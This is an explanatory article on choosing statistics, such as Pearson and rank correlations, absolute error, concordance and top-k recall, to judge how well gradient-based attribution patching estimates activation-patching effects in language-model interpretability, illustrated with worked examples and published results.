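# Choosing a statistic to compare cheap attributions with activation-patching effects

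## What cheap attributions estimate and why their accuracy is hard to summarise

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of this work starts with localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that a given behaviour depends on. The standard experiment for this is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the value computed by one internal part with the value that part computes for another input, lets the rest of the network run, and measures how much the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the method.

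A component is any part of a model that a researcher can patch on its own, such as an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in the text to another), a single neuron or the output of a whole layer, sometimes at only one position. Large language models have too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often use attribution patching (AtP), which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. They judge the estimates by comparing them with effects measured on models small enough to allow it. Researchers have not agreed on a statistic for this comparison, and the choice depends a good deal on what the estimates are for.

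### Activation patching on one prompt pair

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of attribution patching, uses the clean prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Jessica". In this task, called indirect object identification, the sentence mentions two people and repeats the giver's name, and the model must name the recipient. The contrasting prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", so that nothing in the sentence favours Jessica over Michael.

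The researcher first runs the model on the contrasting prompt and stores every component's activation, then runs it on the clean prompt to get the output score. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of "Jessica", the correct name, which rises as that probability falls. In the patched run, the researcher uses the clean prompt again but overwrites one component, such as an attention head at the last position, with its stored value from the Ashley sentence. In a made-up example, if "Jessica" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.50 in the patched run, the score rises from 0.22 to 0.69, and the head's patching effect is the difference, 0.47.

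In symbols, let M be the output score as a function of component i's activation, aᵢ the activation on the clean prompt, and δᵢ the change that takes it to its value on the contrasting prompt. The patching effect is

Δᵢ = M(aᵢ + δᵢ) − M(aᵢ).

Some researchers patch in the opposite direction. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) start from the contrasting prompt, restore one clean activation, and measure how much of the right answer is recovered. They prefer to use the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw output values for the right and the wrong name. They divide the effect by the gap between the clean and the contrasting run, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Roughly, putting a contrasting value in the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean value in the contrasting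 run tests whether it is sufficient. The direction can also affect how well attribution estimates match patching effects. On a set of indirect-object prompts, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of AtP did notably worse against effects measured in the opposite direction, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

The effect also depends on the contrasting prompt. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt instead of swapping in another subject, the peak effect in the language model GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high. A patching effect therefore depends on the component, the prompt pair and the output score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also includes interactions with other components. Researchers nonetheless use it as the reference value when they test estimates that need less compute.

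### The gradient estimate and what it saves

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a linear approximation to the patching effect. The gradient ∇M(aᵢ) is the rate at which the output score changes as component i's activation starts to move away from its clean value. Multiplying that rate by the whole distance gives the attribution score,

gᵢ = ∇M(aᵢ) · δᵢ,

where the dot is a dot product if the activation is a vector. To continue the made-up example, let the head's activation be a single number, 1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the contrasting one, and let the gradient be 0.2. The attribution score is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, against a measured effect of 0.47.

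The formula is exact when M is linear between the two activations, and any error comes from curvature in M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error Δᵢ − gᵢ as ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, plus a remainder that shrinks quickly as patches get smaller. They trace most of the error to non-linear steps later in the network. AtP can miss an important component entirely, for instance when the gradient at the clean activation is close to zero.

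The approximation is attractive because it takes little compute. AtP needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get the activations, and one backward pass to get the gradients, however many components there are. Activation patching needs a further forward pass for each component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons, treating the same neuron at different positions as separate.

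Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both methods on Gemma-2-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. For the 14,336 neurons of one layer, on indirect-object prompts, AtP took 0.29 seconds and exhaustive patching took 125 seconds. The ratio is about 430 to one, well below the number of neurons, partly because the hardware processes the patched runs in batches. At this patching speed, 2.7 billion runs would still take about nine months, on a model roughly an eighth the size of Chinchilla, and would give the effects for only one prompt pair. Researchers usually want an average over many pairs, such as the 120 in the larger indirect-object set of Kramár and colleagues.

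Kramár and colleagues note that an approximation brings no benefit when the components are whole layers and the prompts are short, because activation patching then takes little compute. Researchers can check AtP only where exhaustive patching is still feasible, and those are not the cases in which they need AtP most. Kramár and colleagues ran their checks on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with few sets of prompts because the reference effects took so much compute, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other prompts or to the largest models.

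### A few large effects among many near zero

Most components have little to do with any one behaviour, and some have an effect of exactly zero because of how the experiment is set up. The two sentences about the bar are identical up to and including the comma, and this type of language model computes each position only from that position and earlier ones. The first ten of the fifteen input positions, counting the marker that opens the text, therefore have the same activations on both prompts. For every component at those positions, δᵢ is zero, so the patching effect and the attribution score are zero too. The two measures thus agree perfectly on two thirds of the comparison, regardless of the quality of the approximation.

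Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kramár and colleagues mention successful autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features at a given position for a layer of 500 neurons. Patching a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect.

Components whose activations do differ also vary widely in their effects. Kramár and colleagues plot the measured magnitudes for four Pythia models on a logarithmic axis that spans several powers of ten. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patches every attention head in two newer models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, on a task where the model chooses between two software tools, and averages the results over ten pairs of tools. Fewer than 5% of the heads accounted for a "disproportionate" share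 of the total effect of attention, a word that doesn't specify how large the share was.

On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda patched the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With swapped names and the logit difference as the score, they detected seven heads from the main groups that earlier researchers had found to carry out the task. The count alone is weak evidence of a lopsided distribution, since a normal distribution would also put six or seven of 144 heads that far from the mean. It matters more that earlier work had picked out the detected heads by other means.

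AtP's errors are just as uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on GPT-2. The average error over all components can therefore be very low even when the estimates for a few components, possibly the ones a researcher cares about, are poor.

### Effect estimates and shortlists

Some researchers treat attribution scores as results in their own right. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score every connection between components and cut the least important ones. The remaining components and connections form a circuit that supposedly carries out the behaviour being studied. The method uses only two forward passes and one backward pass and doesn't measure individual effects, so any wrong scores are used uncorrected to choose the circuit. Zhang and colleagues want a number for every component,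 so they measure as many effects as their compute allows and report attribution scores, corrected or uncorrected, as estimates for the rest.

Other researchers use the scores to make a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues patch each component in descending order of the score's magnitude, a step they call verification. The measured effect then replaces the estimate, so the score is used only to decide which components to patch first. They therefore give no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the measured ones.

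A shortlist can miss components with large patching effects but low attribution scores (false negatives), or include components with high attribution scores but small patching effects (false positives). Zhang and Wang describe a false negative in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. A head in layer 4 that helps the model detect a repeated name ranks 7th by patching effect but 27th by attribution score, because AtP underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of 20 heads would omit it and a shortlist of 30 would include it, so how serious the error is depends on how many components the researcher is prepared to verify.

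One attribution method can be better than another for shortlisting components but worse for estimating effect sizes. Suppose a model has 10,000 components, of which five have effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and the rest have none. One method halves every effect. Another gets every effect exactly right except the largest, which it scores as zero. The second method has the lower average absolute error, 0.0001 against 0.00015. But the first is better for making a shortlist, because it puts the five components at the top in the right order, and five patched runs confirm them. The second leaves the most important component tied with 9,995 irrelevant ones, and finding it would take about 5,000 further runs on average. However, anyone who read the first method's scores as effect sizes would underestimate all five effects by half.

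Measures of accuracy also disagree on real results, though less starkly. In one test on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues chose which heads to measure either by the largest attribution scores or by a learned prediction of where AtP errs most. Using the prediction instead of the scores lowered the average absolute error by 11%, but the share of the ten largest effects that the final estimates recovered fell slightly, from 99.2% to 97.0%.

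Headline figures for AtP differ far more than that. For neurons of Gemma-2-9B on factual prompts, Zhang and colleagues report that the errors of plain AtP add up to 1.8% of the summed size of the effects. For the same model on a factual task, Zhang and Wang report an average error of 61% of the range of measured effects, taken over the five components with the largest effects. The two studies also differ in the components they patch, the contrasting prompts and the output score, so the choice of statistic can't explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who saw only the first figure would think attribution patching far more accurate than a reader who saw only the second.

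Researchers have taken four views of what the comparison should measure. On the effect-size view, scores should match the measured effects in magnitude. The usual statistics are the Pearson correlation, which measures the strength of the linear relation between scores and effects, and the mean absolute error. On the ordering view, scores should rank the components in the same order as the measured effects, and Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure this agreement. On the largest-effects view, a shortlist of the highest-scoring components should contain as many as possible of the k components with the largest effects, and top-k recall is the share of those k on the shortlist. On the follow-up view, the best scores have the lowest cost of verified recall, which is the total compute needed to produce the scores and then patch components in score order until the K largest effects have been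 measured.

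## The view that effect sizes should match: Pearson correlation and absolute error

An attribution score, as Nanda defines it, has the same units as the effect it estimates, so a score of 0.40 is a prediction that patching the component will raise the output score by 0.40. On the effect-size view, the comparison should measure how far these predictions are from the measured effects.

On this view, signs matter as well as magnitudes. When the output score is the negative log probability of the right answer, a negative patching effect means the model does better without the component's clean activation. A ranking by magnitude mixes such components with those that support the answer. AtP can also get the sign wrong. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found this in one of two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into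 robot movements. When they reversed the direction words in the instruction ("left" for "right"), AtP gave several layers of that model, π0.5, scores between 0.0002 and 0.0013. The patching effects at those layers ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35, so the scores had the wrong sign and were dozens of times too small.

Researchers can also do arithmetic with sizes that they can't do with ranks. A head with an effect of 0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even if it ranks first by magnitude on every prompt. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top component has ten times the effect of the next one or barely more.

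Comparing effect sizes over all components also avoids the need for a cutoff. When k is 10, top-k recall counts the tenth-ranked component but ignores the eleventh, even if their effects are almost equal. Anyone who uses the scores without verifying them, whether to build a circuit or to publish an estimate for every component, relies on the eleventh score about as much as on the tenth.

### Correlation, slope and absolute error

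The Pearson correlation between the scores gᵢ and the patching effects Δᵢ is

r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(Δᵢ − Δ̄) / √[Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² · Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄)²],

where ḡ and Δ̄ are the averages over all components. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. R squared is the share of the variation in the effects that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. With one set of scores it equals r², so the R squared of 0.27 for the scatter of scores against effects in Syed, Rager and Conmy's paper corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52.

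The slope of the fitted line is r · s_Δ/s_g, where s_Δ and s_g are the standard deviations of the effects and the scores. If the slope is 1, effects differ by 0.1 on average when their scores differ by 0.1. If the slope is 2, those effects differ by 0.2 on average, so the scores understate the difference by half.

The other statistics use the errors directly. The mean absolute error is

MAE = (1/N) Σ|Δᵢ − gᵢ|

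for N components, in the units of the output score. An MAE of 0.001 may be tiny or enormous, depending on the output score and on how large the effects are. Relative error removes the units by dividing the summed absolute error by the summed absolute effects, Σ|Δᵢ − gᵢ| / Σ|Δᵢ|. It has a useful reference point, because a method that gave every component a score of zero would have a relative error of 100%.

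Suppose AtP got every effect exactly right and a researcher then accidentally doubled all the scores. The correlation would still be 1, because its numerator and denominator would both double. R squared would also be 1, but the slope would fall from 1 to 0.5. (Some software computes R squared from the raw scores instead of the fitted line, which would give zero or less.) The relative error would rise from 0 to 100%, the same as if every component were scored zero. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the correlation nor the slope, but it does change the MAE.

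### Agreement and concordance

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to replace an established measurement with an easier one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argued that the correlation coefficient is the wrong statistic for comparing the two. For example, calipers that measure the fat under a person's skin pinch a fold, so they measure two layers of fat. If one researcher records the readings as they are and another halves them, the correlation between their records is 1, but the records can't be combined in one data set.

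Bland and Altman's own data came from 17 people who blew into two meters for peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out. Most readings were between 400 and 650 litres a minute, and the correlation between the meters was 0.94. Yet the small meter could read 80 litres a minute below the large one or 76 above it, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use. The correlation was only 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among those above. It was higher for the whole group because the true values covered a wider range, not because the meters agreed better. In patching, a few large effects among many near-zero components can likewise produce a high correlation.

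Bland and Altman recommend subtracting one measurement from the other for each subject and plotting the difference against the average of the two. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of their mean, and these bounds are called the limits of agreement. Researchers must judge whether differences of that size matter, ideally before they see the data.

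A researcher could do the same with attribution scores by plotting each component's error, Δᵢ − gᵢ. This is in one respect easier than the medical case, where neither flow meter gives the true value. The patching effect is the quantity AtP is supposed to estimate, so apart from rounding, all the disagreement is AtP's error. But the limits of agreement suit AtP badly, because its errors are far from normally distributed. On GPT-2, where four components carry 80% of the error, limits of two standard deviations would be much too wide for nearly every component and probably too narrow for those four. Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms first when differences grow with the size of the measurement, but many patching effects are zero or negative and have no logarithm.

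Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a single number for agreement. A correlation of 1 requires only that the points lie on some rising line, while a concordance of 1 requires that they lie on the 45-degree line through the origin, where both readings are equal. With the formula in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, the concordance between scores and effects is

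ρ_c = 2s_gΔ / (s_g² + s_Δ² + (ḡ − Δ̄)²),

where s_gΔ is their covariance. The documentation of GenStat, a statistics package from VSNi, rewrites this as the Pearson correlation times a correction factor,

C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²).

Here v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the two means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. If the average effect is close to zero and a researcher doubles a set of perfect scores, v is 2, u is close to zero, and the concordance is about 0.8.

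Penn State illustrates the coefficient with a clinical trial in which nurses drew participants' blood every hour through the night to measure cortisol. The researchers wanted to know whether they could draw it every two hours instead. The concordance between the two results was 0.95, and they adopted the two-hour schedule. AtP raises a similar question, whether a procedure that takes less work can replace one that takes more. However, Penn State assumes that both measurements are roughly normally distributed, and patching effects are not.

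Pearson correlation and absolute error can give conflicting results even when everyone agrees that effect sizes should match. The earlier made-up model, with the same two estimation methods, is an example. Five of its 10,000 components have effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rest have effects of zero.

| Statistic | Method that halves every effect | Method that misses the largest effect |
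|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| R squared | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Slope | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Concordance | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| MAE | 0.00015 | 0.00010 |
| Relative error | 50% | 33% |

The slope is perfect for the method that misses the most important component. The halving method scores better on concordance and the other method scores better on MAE, because the concordance formula depends on squared errors. Missing the component whose effect is 1.0 adds 1.0 to the sum of squared errors, while halving all five effects adds 0.55. The halving method has the larger sum of absolute errors, 1.5 against 1.0. A researcher who wants sizes to match must still decide whether one large miss is worse than several moderate ones.

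Attribution patching researchers sometimes read a correlation as evidence about size. For GR00T N1.7, the other robot model in their study, Wulff and Cangelosi report a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972, and conclude that AtP closely approximates both the magnitude and the order of the effects. The Spearman value supports the claim about order. The Pearson value would be the same if every score were ten times too small, so the claim about magnitude needs a slope or an absolute error. They also give a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸ for the correlation, but a small p-value only rules out that scores and effects are unrelated, which Bland and Altman considered irrelevant to agreement. For π0.5, the model with the wrong signs, the Pearson correlation was 0.089. A value that low is evidence of a mismatch in size, because scores with such a weak linear relation to the effects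 can't match them in size unless the effects hardly vary.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published set of Pearson correlations for an alternative to AtP. Like AtP, its method, relevance patching, multiplies a change in activation by a coefficient, but it replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that explains a network's output by passing shares of it backwards from layer to layer.

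RelP changes only the backward pass. A normalisation layer, for instance, divides activations by their spread, which itself depends on the activations. RelP treats the spread as a constant, so the step becomes linear in the backward pass. It does something similar with the activation functions inside the MLP layers, the parts of the model that process each position separately. Where a model multiplies two signals, RelP assigns half of the product to each. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients. The method needs no more passes than AtP. Circuit researchers have begun to use it, for example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

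Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. They built each contrasting prompt by swapping the subject and the indirect object, and used a logit difference as the output score. In eight models, they patched the outputs of attention layers and MLP layers, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each method's scores with the patching effects.

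| Model | AtP, residual stream | AtP, attention | AtP, MLP | RelP, residual stream | RelP, attention | RelP, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 | 0.884 | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.898 | 0.986 | 0.967 |
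| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 | 0.922 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The widest gap, which the abstract highlights, is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation is 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for AtP. Over the eight models, the median correlation for MLP outputs is 0.96 for RelP and 0.50 for AtP. For attention outputs, AtP already does well in most models, and RelP adds little. RelP does worst on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where none of its correlations exceeds 0.63. This is a concern because the method is meant for models too large to patch exhaustively, although one model of that size can't show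 whether size is the reason.

The correlations are harder to interpret because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't state how many points enter each one. They sum the scores over the dimensions of each activation, but a point could still be a layer, a layer at one token position, or a layer at one position on one prompt. For GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and 100 prompts of 16 tokens each, these options would give 36, 576 or 57,600 points.

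With few points, a single layer can determine the correlation. Suppose that 35 of 36 layers had effects of 1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers, and that AtP got all 35 right. If it gave the remaining layer, which had no effect, a score of 10, the correlation would be about 0.5. With a score of 100, it would be about 0.06. Something like this may have happened here, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots for GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M show that AtP is less reliable at the first MLP layer in particular. A correlation of 0.006 means that something went badly wrong with AtP's scores for GPT-2 Large, but most of those scores could still have been good.

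The correlations also don't show that RelP's scores have the right size. RelP deliberately changes the coefficients, and a Pearson correlation can't detect scores that are uniformly too small or too large. A slope, a concordance or an MAE would settle this, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report none of them.

The other experiment also doesn't show whether RelP's scores are the right size. It compared circuits built in Pythia-70M using RelP with circuits built using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over several steps (ten in this case) and so takes more compute. The task was subject-verb agreement, which means choosing a singular or plural verb to fit the subject. The RelP circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as the integrated-gradients circuits did. But a feature or neuron entered a circuit if its score exceeded a threshold, and the experiment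 tried a range of thresholds, so scores half the proper size would have produced the same circuits at half the threshold.

### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues use the MAE as their main measure, and their method, GUIDED-AP, shows the benefit of reducing absolute error directly. It builds on the observation that AtP's errors on a given prompt often tend in the same direction. If most scores are slightly too low, a researcher can estimate the shortfall from a small sample and raise all the other scores by that amount.

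For one prompt and one layer, the method first computes ordinary attribution scores for all the neurons. It sorts the neurons by the magnitude of their scores into eight groups of equal size and draws eight neurons from each. It then uses activation patching to measure the true effects of these 64 neurons, which gives the errors of their scores. The median error becomes the correction, which the method adds to the score of every neuron it doesn't measure. It also patches the 192 neurons with the largest scores outside the sample. The final estimates are exact for the 256 measured neurons and corrected for the rest, which number 14,080 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B.

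The obvious alternative is to spend all the measurements on the neurons with the largest scores and leave the other estimates alone. Zhang and colleagues write the advantage of their method over this baseline as

N(MAE₀ − MAE) = H − E − C,

where MAE₀ is the error of the baseline. H is the reduction in summed error that the best possible common correction would bring. E is the part of it lost because a sample gives only an approximate correction, and C is the error that the baseline removes by measuring more of the high-scoring neurons. The method wins when the unmeasured errors lean clearly one way and the sample is good enough to show by how much. On Gemma-2-9B, the sample captured 96% to 97% of the benefit of the best correction.

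Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same runtime and compared them on 100 prompts for each of three tasks, in three layers of Gemma-2-9B. GUIDED-AP's MAE was 17% lower on the indirect-object task, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. Its error was lower on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in every task. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

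The errors were small enough for rounding to matter. In a comparison on 30 factual prompts, the relative error was 1.73% for the baseline and 1.23% for GUIDED-AP. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference effects on Gemma-2-9B with a more precise final step, the reductions in MAE fell to between 10% and 23%. They rose to between 16% and 25% when the exact measurements also used the higher precision. Bland and Altman pointed out that two methods can't agree more closely than each agrees with itself on repeated measurement, and rounding sets a similar limit for patching.

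The choice of sample mattered. Zhang and colleagues tried correcting the remaining scores with the exact measurements that researchers already have after verifying the top of a shortlist. This raised the MAE in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task with Gemma-2-9B. The errors of the highest-scoring neurons don't resemble those of ordinary ones. In the original correction, replacing the median of the 64 sampled errors with their mean cut the gain on the indirect-object task from 17% to 5%, because a few large errors distort the mean.

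Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that use second derivatives or integrate gradients along the path between the two activations. These methods took 19 to 170 seconds per layer, compared with one to three seconds for GUIDED-AP, and left more error. The test put them at somewhat of a disadvantage because they corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest scores and kept AtP's estimates for the rest, which account for most of GUIDED-AP's advantage.

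The compute GUIDED-AP saves depends on how much error a researcher will accept. Zhang and colleagues measured how many neurons the baseline must check, in order of score, to reduce the relative error on Gemma-2-9B to 1%.

| Task | GUIDED-AP: relative error | GUIDED-AP: seconds per layer | Verification alone: checks to reach 1% | Verification alone: seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.94% | 2.08 | 2,416 | 16.37 |
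| Factual completion | 1.20% | 1.30 | 5,664 | 21.84 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.71% | 1.25 | 32 | 0.43 |

GUIDED-AP is 7.9 times as fast on the indirect-object task, about three times as slow on subject-verb agreement, and misses the target on factual completion. At a target of 2%, plain AtP is good enough on all three tasks without any checks. At 0.5%, verification alone has to check between 5,472 and 9,904 of the 14,336 neurons, and GUIDED-AP with its 256 measurements never reaches the target. So a researcher who uses relative error avoids choosing k but has to choose a tolerance, and the best method depends on that choice. The tolerance also applies only to the total. A neuron whose effect makes up 1% of the summed effects could have a score of zero without pushing the relative error above 1%, provided the other scores were right.

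Researchers often want a component's average effect over many prompts rather than its effect on one. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each attention head, which works if AtP's error for a given head is similar from prompt to prompt. For each combination of model and task, they measured 1,600 effects on 50 calibration prompts, always choosing the heads with the largest scores. They then added each head's average error to its average score on 100 new prompts, without measuring any effects on those prompts. On factual completion, this cut the MAE of the average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and by 79% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although they had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads. Estimating the averages from the 1,600 measured effects alone gave 6 to 15 times as much error as correcting the scores, and more error than uncorrected AtP. The scores evidently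 contain a good deal of information about effect size, even where they need correction.

However, the same procedure raised the error by 52% on the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A correction helps a head only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. If the scores are 0.10 too low on average, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves one of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues explain that they measured each head on the prompts where its score was large, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical. For subject-verb agreement, they couldn't establish a gain on either model.

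Zhang and colleagues project that, even where the correction works, an analysis must cover roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before the benefit justifies the compute spent on calibration. For shorter analyses, they project that researchers do better to spend that compute on checking high-scoring heads. Researchers could also use the calibration prompts to predict which heads have the largest errors and check those first, but this becomes worthwhile only after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts, with 16 checks on each. In projections for 1,000 prompts, 108 of 120 comparisons favoured checking the highest-scoring heads, and none favoured choosing heads by predicted error.

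### Lower error without better recall

None of these gains in absolute error reliably helped find the components that matter most. On single prompts, GUIDED-AP and verification alone both recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the 17% to 26% difference in MAE made practically no difference to recall. Both methods already measure the neurons with the largest effects, and the gain came from the thousands of neurons they don't measure. The correction adds the same number to the score of every unmeasured neuron, which changes neither the ranking of those neurons nor the Pearson correlation between their scores and effects.

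Recall can fall while the MAE improves, as it did for the attention heads of Qwen3-8B. In that case, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the method that predicts AtP's errors from the curvature of the output score and checks the heads with the largest predicted errors. A head with a large effect but a small predicted error then goes unchecked, and a modest error in its estimate may drop it out of the top ten. In some other indirect-object settings with 16 checks per prompt, recall fell by three to seven percentage points. Most of the changes in recall were too small to distinguish from no change.

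The results for average effects support the same conclusion. On factual completion, the correction removed at least three quarters of the error, but Zhang and colleagues could not show that it improved recall of the ten largest average effects. The correction is clearly worth using for publishing those averages, but it has no demonstrated benefit for choosing which ten heads to study.

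## The view that the order should match: Spearman and Kendall rank correlation

Many researchers use only the order of attribution scores, not their size. Kramár and colleagues verify components in descending order of score, so doubling every score would not change their procedure. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ranked the 5,120 attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by how much each one helps to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, then removed heads starting from the top. After they had removed 125 heads, accuracy had fallen from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. On the ordering view, the comparison should measure whether scores and patching effects put the components in the same order.

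A distortion of scale also leaves the ranks unchanged, provided it affects all components in the same way. Pinier and colleagues use the probability of the right answer as their output score. This can't exceed 1, but a linear estimate has no upper limit. Suppose five components had effects of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and AtP gave them scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 8.0. The Pearson correlation would be only 0.77, even though AtP put the components in the right order. But AtP's errors often differ from one component to the next, which can change the order.

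A single extreme score also changes a rank correlation less than a Pearson correlation. In the earlier made-up case of 36 layers, one bad score reduced the Pearson correlation to about 0.5 or 0.06, depending on its size. Spearman's rank correlation would be above 0.94 either way, because the bad score can't rank higher than first.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values. If no two components are tied, it simplifies to

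ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between component i's rank by score and its rank by patching effect. Kendall's tau compares components two at a time. A pair is concordant if the component with the higher score also has the higher effect, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among the N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs,

τ = (C − D) / [N(N − 1)/2].

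Both statistics run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. In the following made-up example, AtP underestimates the most important component, A.

| Component | Patching effect | Rank by effect | Attribution score | Rank by score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0.45 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 | 0 |
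| E | 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Two of the ten pairs (A and B, A and C) are in the wrong order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is easier to interpret, since 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order.

If AtP had instead swapped A with B and D with E, two pairs would again be discordant and tau would still be 0.6. But rho would rise to 0.8, because it squares the differences in rank, so one component two places out lowers rho more than two components each one place out.

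### Signed and absolute values

Before ranking components, a researcher has to decide whether to keep the signs. Components with large negative effects rank at the bottom by signed value but near the top by absolute value. AtP sometimes gets the sign wrong, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, also warns. The next table compares a method that makes this mistake with one that gets every sign right but gets the sizes wrong.

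| Component | Patching effect | Scores with wrong signs | Scores with wrong sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| E | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Spearman's rho, signed values | | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Spearman's rho, absolute values | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Whether to rank by absolute or signed value depends on how the researcher will use the ranking. Kramár and colleagues look for components that matter in either direction, so they need to rank by absolute value. Pinier and colleagues look for heads that raise the probability of the right answer when restored, so they need signed values, which put heads that lower it at the bottom.

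### Ties among inactive components

Components with the same activation on both prompts, such as those at the first ten positions in the sentences about the bar, are tied at exactly zero in both rankings. If a researcher adds ten of these components to the five in the first example, Kendall's tau will depend on how ties are treated, even though the scores of the original five haven't changed.

| Treatment of the ten inactive components | Kendall's tau |
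|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.60 |
| Average over all random ways of breaking the ties (tau-a) | 0.53 |
| Exclude tied pairs from the denominator (tau-b) | 0.93 |
| Break the ties by index number in both rankings | 0.96 |

Spearman's rho usually gives tied components their average rank, and it would rise from 0.70 to 0.98.

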